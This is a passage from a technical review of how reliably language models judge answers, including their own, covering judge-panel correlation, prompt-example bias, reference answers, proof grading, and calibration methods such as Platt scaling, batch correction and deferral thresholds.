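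More varied panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their replies with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be wrong. On a second set of statements the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten judges of paired answers, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

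### Correcting the average

Jain and colleagues' second remedy estimates how lenient each judge is and allows for it. If a model's true share of valid comments is g, a judge's expected yes-rate is

yes-rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

where TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates. For the judge in the table above, a yes-rate of 94.4% points back to a g of about 92%. The method fits this equation to all 196 pairs of author and judge at once, and uses the human labels to hold the estimates in place.

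With human labels for five models, the method's error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. With labels for one, it did about as well as the best voting rule, and with none, its largest error was 15.8 points. The method needs human labels because a high yes-rate could mean either good comments or lenient judges.

The equation also assumes that a judge's two rates are the same whichever model wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues' results contradict this, since judges caught fewer errors by strong models. The assumption did little harm among these six models, five of which had valid shares between 92.8% and 95.4%, but it could do more harm with a much stronger model. The correction, like the related one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), adjusts an average without changing the verdict on any single answer.

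### Examples in the prompt can move the threshold

A judge's prompt often includes a few graded examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of yes and no among those examples affects the verdicts. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared a model's answers about short videos with reference answers. Its verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher probability, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5 on P(True).

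The researchers changed the four examples but kept the same answers, 200 from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people graded the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The true positive and true negative rates below are calculated from the study's error counts.

| Examples, yes to no | NExT-QA: accepted | TPR | TNR | MSVD-QA: accepted | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
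| 1 to 3 | 58.0% | 73% | 62% | 64.0% | 76% | 58% |
| 2 to 2, first set | 55.5% | 63% | 54% | 61.5% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 to 2, second set | 55.0% | 68% | 62% | 66.0% | 79% | 56% |
| 3 to 1 | 86.0% | 94% | 24% | 83.0% | 90% | 29% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | | | 63.5% | | |

With three yes examples out of four, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three no examples, it stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. On NExT-QA, the yes-heavy examples made the judge more lenient, moving the criterion c from about −0.1 to −1.1. They didn't much affect its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since d′ was 0.8, within the 0.4 to 0.9 range of the other example sets.

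Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "Yes", so "Yes" examples added to that lean, while "No" examples first had to cancel it. The table gives little support for this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases. The researchers could have tested the idea using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but they didn't record them.

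The evidence for the asymmetry comes from one small judge, one yes-heavy set and one no-heavy set, both reused for the second group of questions. The yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types, and nobody tried four examples that were all no. A check with one example instead of four found an effect in the same direction. Acceptance was 5.1 and 7.4 points higher when that example was a yes, and one of the sets behind this result had the usual mix. However, this check used the full test sets, where the example could also change the answers being graded.

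Balanced examples are an easy precaution, but they did not make this judge reliable. It matched the human acceptance rate because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. Even with the no-heavy set, it got 63 of 200 NExT-QA verdicts wrong.

### Stronger judges with a reference answer

Recent models do far better when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers provided. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and none fell below 92.7%.

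These figures partly measure agreement among the judges, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the combinations gave it. That rule settled 553 of the answers. People decided the other 47, on which accuracy averaged 64.4%.

Judges with similar accuracy erred in different directions. False acceptances made up 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors but 41.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so a preference for a related model may have contributed to Flash's figure. Longer prompts, with detailed rules and more examples, made nine of the ten models stricter. Across 12,000 verdicts per prompt type, false acceptances fell from about 330 to 249, but false rejections rose from about 76 to 226.

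More reasoning did not change accuracy here, unlike in *Hard2Verify*, where judges had to find mistakes in proofs themselves. Comparing two short answers probably requires less reasoning. In a smaller example from *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), Qwen3-8B agreed with hand grading on 87 of 93 answers without step-by-step reasoning, and adding reasoning did not improve the result.

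Some judges with good material to work from still err towards no. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that had the official answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because they were correct but not specific enough. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to grade answers about geography. The model agreed with a human grader on whether an answer was acceptable or faulty 91.6% of the time, and chose the harsher of four labels in 65% of their disagreements.

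A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. When the replacements were random names or terms of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A reasoning version of Qwen3 30B scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. Older judges are therefore risky where facts have changed since their training, because they may mark an up-to-date answer wrong even when given the right reference.

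The reference also has to suit the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), three judges checked whether claims followed from a source text. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, despite a price difference of at least tenfold. For news summaries, a correct reference summary did not help without the article. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the summary alone and 0.565 with neither, presumably because a good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out.

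### Proofs and other work that is harder to check

Prompted judges grade mathematical proofs fairly well, even though proofs can't be graded by matching a final answer. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive open models on 1,000 olympiad proofs with reference solutions. Human graders had passed 34% of the proofs. The first two columns are calculated from the study's precision and recall.

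| Accept the proof if | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts it | 81% | 90% | 87.3% |
| Two of the three models accept it | 91% | 84% | 86.3% |
| All three models accept it | 78% | 93% | 87.9% |

Requiring unanimity, which lets any one judge veto an answer, made the panel stricter but not clearly better than its best member. On a sample of 200 proofs, the two best inexpensive models agreed with people about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. These judges rejected far more bad work than those in *Beyond Consensus*, but they were newer, had reference solutions and faced a different task, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

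Without a reference solution, the choice of judge and prompt matters more. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step checks cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Smaller models more often accepted flawed proofs. The judge sometimes repeated a faulty step as if it were sound, or filled in a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

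Naik and colleagues reduced these errors by asking one model 12 times with eight different prompts, some of which told it to look for particular kinds of mistake. They accepted a proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were positive. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Varying what the judge looks for can help without changing the model, but the researchers needed human-graded proofs to choose the prompts and the threshold.

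Model judges are less reliable when the question itself contains the error, or when they have to score quality on a scale. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), one problem asked for a proof of a false statement in algebra. Human graders gave the invented proofs 0, while nearly every frontier-model judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges matched people's yes-or-no labels 96% to 98% of the time. But when they scored the quality of legal reasoning, the best judge, GPT-5.5, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with human scores.

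Judges are also still often lenient when they must work out for themselves whether something succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether AI agents completed tasks on computers, and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, or about two for the strongest judges. A few models, including GPT-5.2, made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances.

When there is no reference answer, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the standard. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this helped judges catch more wrong answers when their own answer was correct, but made them reject more correct answers when it was wrong.

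## What can calibration repair, and what can it not?

Calibration can correct verdicts that are always yes or always no because the threshold is in the wrong place. It can also correct the estimated accuracy of a whole set of answers when the judge is too lenient. It cannot make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That requires new information, for example from the model's internal activations.

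### Moving the threshold

The simplest repair is to change the threshold and keep the scores. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 label texts as positive or negative. With one prompt, negative texts often scored above 0.5, so the model labelled them positive. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the same scores.

To set a threshold for P(True), a developer can grade a sample of answers and choose the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach a target accuracy, since the lowest accepts the most answers. The threshold will usually perform better on that sample than on new answers, because it is partly fitted to chance features of the sample. To address this, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides the answers into ten parts, chooses a threshold on nine, and measures coverage (how many answers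 are accepted) on the tenth, repeating this for each part. If no threshold reaches the target on the nine parts, coverage on the tenth counts as zero.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

Changing the threshold repairs the yes-or-no verdicts, but a score of 0.9 may still not mean a 90% chance that the answer is correct. Two common methods change the scores themselves. Both work on the log-odds, logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)], which are zero when p is 0.5. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

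Temperature scaling: p′ = σ(logit(p) / T)

Platt scaling: p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Software fits T for temperature scaling, or a and b for Platt scaling, to a set of graded answers. With a = 1 and b = −2, Platt scaling turns scores of 0.90 and 0.80 into 0.55 and 0.35, so the second verdict changes from yes to no. Temperature scaling largely repaired a chat model's probabilities in 2022, but it can't change a verdict because it keeps every score on the same side of 0.5.

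Shen (2026) shows in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that if every score is above 0.5 and the accuracy is below 0.5, the calibration error is more than 0.5 minus the accuracy at any temperature, because the average score stays above 0.5. Shen tested eleven open models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, using confidence scores that the models wrote as numbers. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was at the limit of the search range, and the remaining error was close to 0.5 minus the accuracy.

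| Model and questions | Accuracy | Error, raw | Error, temperature | Error, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Platt scaling reduced Gemma 3 1B's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030, but as measured by AUROC, the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The rescaled scores are well calibrated only because they are all close to the model's low accuracy.

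### Why the ranking does not improve

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A strictly increasing adjustment preserves that order, including ties, so it can't change the AUROC. Shen extends the argument to selective prediction. Any set of answers selected by a threshold on the new scale can also be selected by a threshold on the old one, so the available trade-offs between coverage and errors stay the same.

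Platt scaling is strictly increasing only if the slope a is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations. If wrong answers tend to get higher scores, as with TinyLlama's P(True) on TruthfulQA, the fit can produce a negative a, which reverses the ranking of the answers and raises the AUROC above 0.5.

Measurements agree with the proof. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to probabilities that models reported in forecasts about scientific evidence, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.003. The small changes probably arose because the study fitted separate curves to different parts of the data, which can reorder forecasts from different parts. After scaling, Qwen3 without reasoning had a Brier score of 0.2315. The study's breakdown of that score implies that always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored about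 0.249, which is only slightly worse.

About 100 graded answers can be enough to correct calibration on new data. *Pinocchio* (2026), which trains a separate estimator of uncertainty on the answers of seven models, used that many to cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050. The estimator was worse at ranking answers in subject areas missing from its training, and rescaling did not fix this.

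Platt scaling has only two adjustable numbers, so its curve may not fit the data. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case where Platt scaling leaves calibration error even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, is more flexible but gives many different scores the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases it left only one. These ties can change the AUROC, and they leave fewer thresholds to choose from.

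Checking calibration requires graded answers. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of calibration error made without them is off by at least 0.5 on average. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 1. The calibration error is 0 if all the answers are right and 1 if all are wrong, but the questions, answers and scores look the same either way. The safest estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases.

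How much rescaling helps P(True) therefore depends on how well the scores already rank the answers. In Phalod's results on ARC, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B ranked their answers about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. But when the prompt presented the task as an audit, Phi-2's calibration error was 0.080 and Qwen's was 0.275. Rescaling could probably remove much of Qwen's error and leave a useful score. The distilled DeepSeek model had an error of 0.320, but its AUROC was close to 0.5, so rescaling could do little more than give every answer a score near the model's accuracy of 28%. Phalod applied temperature scaling only to the answer likelihood, so these effects on P(True) are predictions.

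Sometimes another score is a better starting point for calibration than P(True). In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), P(True) had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 on questions about tables. For one Gemini model it was 0.507, so calibrating P(True) would have had almost no benefit for that model's users. The confidence that the same model stated in words or numbers had an AUROC of 0.812.

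Software also has to renormalise P(True) before rescaling it. Platt scaling can't replace this step, because it keeps the order of the raw scores, which renormalisation can change. Rounding can also cause a problem, since a score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. Software can avoid this by calculating the renormalised score's log-odds as log p(True) − log p(False) before rounding.

### Estimating the answer prior without labels

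Graded answers take work to collect, so some methods try to measure a model's leaning towards one reply without them, then remove it. Zhao and colleagues replaced the text that GPT-3 had to classify with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" a probability of 0.5, but GPT-3 gave it 0.618. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on "N/A". With two labels, this moves the threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618, which is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.48. They call this calibration but distinguish it from matching probabilities to actual frequencies, which their method doesn't attempt.

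The model's bias toward one answer depends on the whole prompt, including the order of its examples. When three positive examples came before one negative example, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of texts negative. The correction therefore has to be measured again for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues averaged their measurement over three kinds of empty input, and accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points across their tasks.

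An empty P(True) prompt might have "N/A" as both the question and the proposed answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found a problem with prompts of this kind on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The model leans towards yes because the two copies of "N/A" match, so the leaning measured with such a prompt is wrong for real questions.

Their alternative averages the scores over a batch of real, ungraded inputs and subtracts the average from each score. About ten inputs were enough for good results. The table gives accuracies for two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

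| Model and tasks | Uncorrected | Empty input | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| PaLM 2-S, average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, average of 13 tasks | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

Subtracting the batch average treats a high yes-rate as a bias, even when most answers are correct. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct. The judge gives log-odds of 4 to half of the correct answers, 2 to the other half and −2 to the wrong ones, so all its verdicts are right at the usual threshold of zero. Subtracting the average of 2.5 leaves 1.5, −0.5 and −4.5, and the judge now rejects 45 correct answers. If half the answers had been wrong, the average would have been 0.5 and subtracting it would have changed no verdicts.

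This is a realistic danger for self-evaluation, since capable models often get more than 90% of a test right. One remedy is to subtract only a fraction of the average, chosen using graded data. When Zhou and colleagues did this, average accuracy on the 13 tasks rose from 74.3% to 75.3%. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) instead calculate the average on a set where each reply is correct equally often. For P(True), that would mean equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which someone has to grade. The same grades could be used for Platt scaling, which can also adjust the slope.

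Bhatt and Ivanova compared the three corrections on ordinary yes-or-no questions. The gains below are averages over four question sets, in percentage points.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Uncorrected accuracy | Empty input | Batch average | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 69.5% | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Chat version | 81.7% | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |

The chat version had much less room to improve. All the question sets were balanced, so the comparison doesn't test the batch average on unbalanced ones, where it is most likely to fail. The corrections also transferred badly. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. A correction measured on another model or with another prompt succeeded in only 10% of cases, and one from another question set in 22%.

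None of these three papers tests its correction on P(True); the closest task they test is QNLI. The methods should help most when a model is simply biased toward one word. They subtract the same amount from every score, so they can't single out the wrong answers that a model mistakes for correct ones.

### Correcting a reported accuracy

A developer who only wants to know what share of answers is correct doesn't need to repair the individual verdicts. The yes-rate equation that Jain and colleagues used is enough. With p for the yes-rate, θ for the true share of correct answers, q1 for the judge's true positive rate and q0 for its true negative rate, it reads

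p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0) = θ × (q0 + q1 − 1) + 1 − q0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a model's answers, and earlier grading showed that it accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones. The estimated share of correct answers is (0.85 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. As a check, if 60 of 100 answers are correct, the judge accepts 57 of those and 28 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 85.

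If the judge rejects only 5% of wrong answers, the denominator is 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0. The judge then accepts 95% of answers whether they are right or wrong, so its yes-rate is 95% at any true accuracy θ, and no formula can recover θ from it. The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is also zero for a coin flip and small for any judge that nearly always gives the same verdict.

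A small denominator magnifies sampling error. The approximate variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where n is the number of answers judged, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers graded by people to measure the two rates. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 graded answers of each kind, the estimate of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.80. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.67. For a judge this lenient, the human grades are worth more on their own.

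The paper derives when a judge is worth using. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even if the judge can assess unlimited answers for free. The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

The interval also depends on how the graded answers are split between right and wrong. The paper proposes grading ten of each first, then using those results to decide how to split the rest. Its rule assumes that both rates are close to 1. For the lenient judge above, it would assign about 80 of 200 grades to wrong answers, while the optimum under the variance formula is about 117.

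### When the answers change

The accuracy formula still works if the share of correct answers changes, because q1 and q0 describe the judge's behaviour towards correct and wrong answers separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirmed this in simulations, where three alternatives that also use graded answers became biased. One of them was the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average error on the graded answers to its new yes-rate.

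The formula fails if the judge treats the new answers differently, as judges tend to do when a stronger model wrote them. Suppose the lenient judge's true negative rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20 on such answers, and 60% of them are correct. Its yes-rate is then 0.89, and the formula with the old rate estimates accuracy at 0.76, which is 16 points too high because it attributes the extra yeses to correct answers. The paper suggests measuring separate rates for groups such as short and long answers and correcting within each group, which requires more grading.

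Rescaled scores are more fragile because they also depend on the share of correct answers. Suppose Platt scaling, fitted on data where 60% of answers are correct, gives an answer a score of 0.60. That score equals the average, so it is no evidence for or against the answer being correct. On a new set where 90% are correct and the judge behaves as before, the same answer should score 0.90.

### Training on graded answers

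The ranking can improve only if the score depends on something that P(True) leaves out. One option is to train the model on answers that people or software have graded, so that it learns which features go with mistakes. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued for this, and the trained P(IK) of 2022 was an earlier example. Such training can change the order of the scores, which rescaling can't, but what the model learns may not apply to other kinds of question, as happened with P(IK).

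*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines self-evaluation with the model's internal activations. Its system, LaaB, treats the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer as another reply that may be wrong. It trains one small detector on activations from when the model answers, to predict whether the answer is right, and another on activations from when the model gives its verdict, to predict whether the verdict is right.

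The two predictions are linked because a yes verdict is right exactly when the answer is right, and a no verdict is right exactly when the answer is wrong. If the verdict is no and the verdict detector gives it a 20% chance of being right, that implies an 80% chance that the answer is right. Training penalises differences between this converted prediction and the answer detector's prediction. The finished system uses only the answer detector, so it doesn't need a verdict from the model.

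The table gives macro F1 scores averaged over four question sets. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two classes and averages the results, so a judge that always says yes scores badly. The detectors here use the model's activations.

| Model | Written self-judgement | Answer detector alone | With LaaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.9 |
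| Qwen2.5 32B | 69.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.3 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

Most of the gain comes from training a detector, and linking it to self-judgement adds 0.9 to 1.5 points. Some of the detector's advantage may come from a better threshold. The self-judgement column uses the model's written yes or no, and Mistral's verdicts seem one-sided, given its score of 47.3 and accuracy of 62.4%. A different threshold might have improved them, but the study reports no AUROCs that would settle this.

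A variant gives better evidence that the activations hold information missing from the verdict. It uses only the verdict detector and reverses the verdicts that the detector classifies as wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, this scored 73.5 on average, compared with 61.2 for the original verdicts.

Mi and colleagues also trained LaaB on three question sets and tested it on the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, it beat plain self-judgement by about 9 to 11 points on three of the four sets, but by only 2 points on the MMLU exam questions (59.3 against 57.3). The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial model can't use it.

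### Correcting by subgroup

A single curve for all answers can hide opposite errors. If a judge is overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones, its scores may look calibrated on average, and Platt scaling will correct little. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, which looks for groups where the judge's confidence is systematically wrong and corrects the confidence in each group. CaLLM can also change the ranking because it uses a numerical representation of how the two candidate answers differ, in addition to the judge's score.

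The judge, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, stated its confidence that people would prefer the first of two answers. The table shows how often its choices matched theirs.

| Data | Comparisons | Raw | Platt | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79% | 80% | 81% |

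The paper also proves when correcting groups must raise accuracy. Suppose CaLLM reverses 10% of the choices, and its scores for the new choices average 0.65. If those scores are calibrated, the new choices are right 65% of the time and the old ones were right 35% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore rises by 10% of the 30-point difference, or 3 points. If the scores are only approximately calibrated, the remaining error is subtracted from this gain.

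Specifying a suspected bias helps calibration correct it. On PKU, the study's measure of length-related calibration error fell from 22.5% to 5.6% when CaLLM had no information about length groups, and to 2.8% when it did. On MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, errors of about 12% remained. Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from correcting the judge, because CaLLM could have learned from the representations which answers people like.

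The study covers preferences between two answers and leaves the scoring of single answers for later work. For P(True), it might be useful to group answers by length or subject, but a developer would need enough graded answers in each group.

### How much can a small model safely decide?

Deferral means a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise hands the question to a person. Shen asked when a small model's stated confidence is good enough to guarantee a maximum error rate among the questions it answers.

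For each combination of model and question set, 200 graded questions were used to fit Platt scaling and choose a threshold. A threshold passed if, with 95% confidence, the error rate among answers scoring above it was no higher than the permitted rate. The test also adjusted for the number of thresholds tried, because trying more makes it likelier that one will pass by chance.

At a permitted error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations passed.

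| Model and questions | Questions answered | Errors among them | Errors if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

On ARC, the two models passed mainly because they were already accurate. The threshold removed a large share of the errors only on TruthfulQA, where the model deferred more than half of the questions.

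No combination passed at 10%, partly because few questions were graded. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, a model that answered all 200 could pass with at most 12 errors, or 6%. Allowing for several thresholds lowers this limit further.

Thresholds chosen on one set of questions were unsafe on another. When Shen took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% limit and applied them to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Fitting a temperature to each set of questions reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over. Its confidence on TruthfulQA barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.519), so rescaling could do little to help.

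These limits apply to stated confidence, but P(True) may do better. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.579 in Shen's study, while P(True) reached 0.886 in Phalod's. The model chose its answers differently in the two studies, with accuracies of 88% and 60%, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Shen's test could also be run on P(True), with 200 graded answers for each use.
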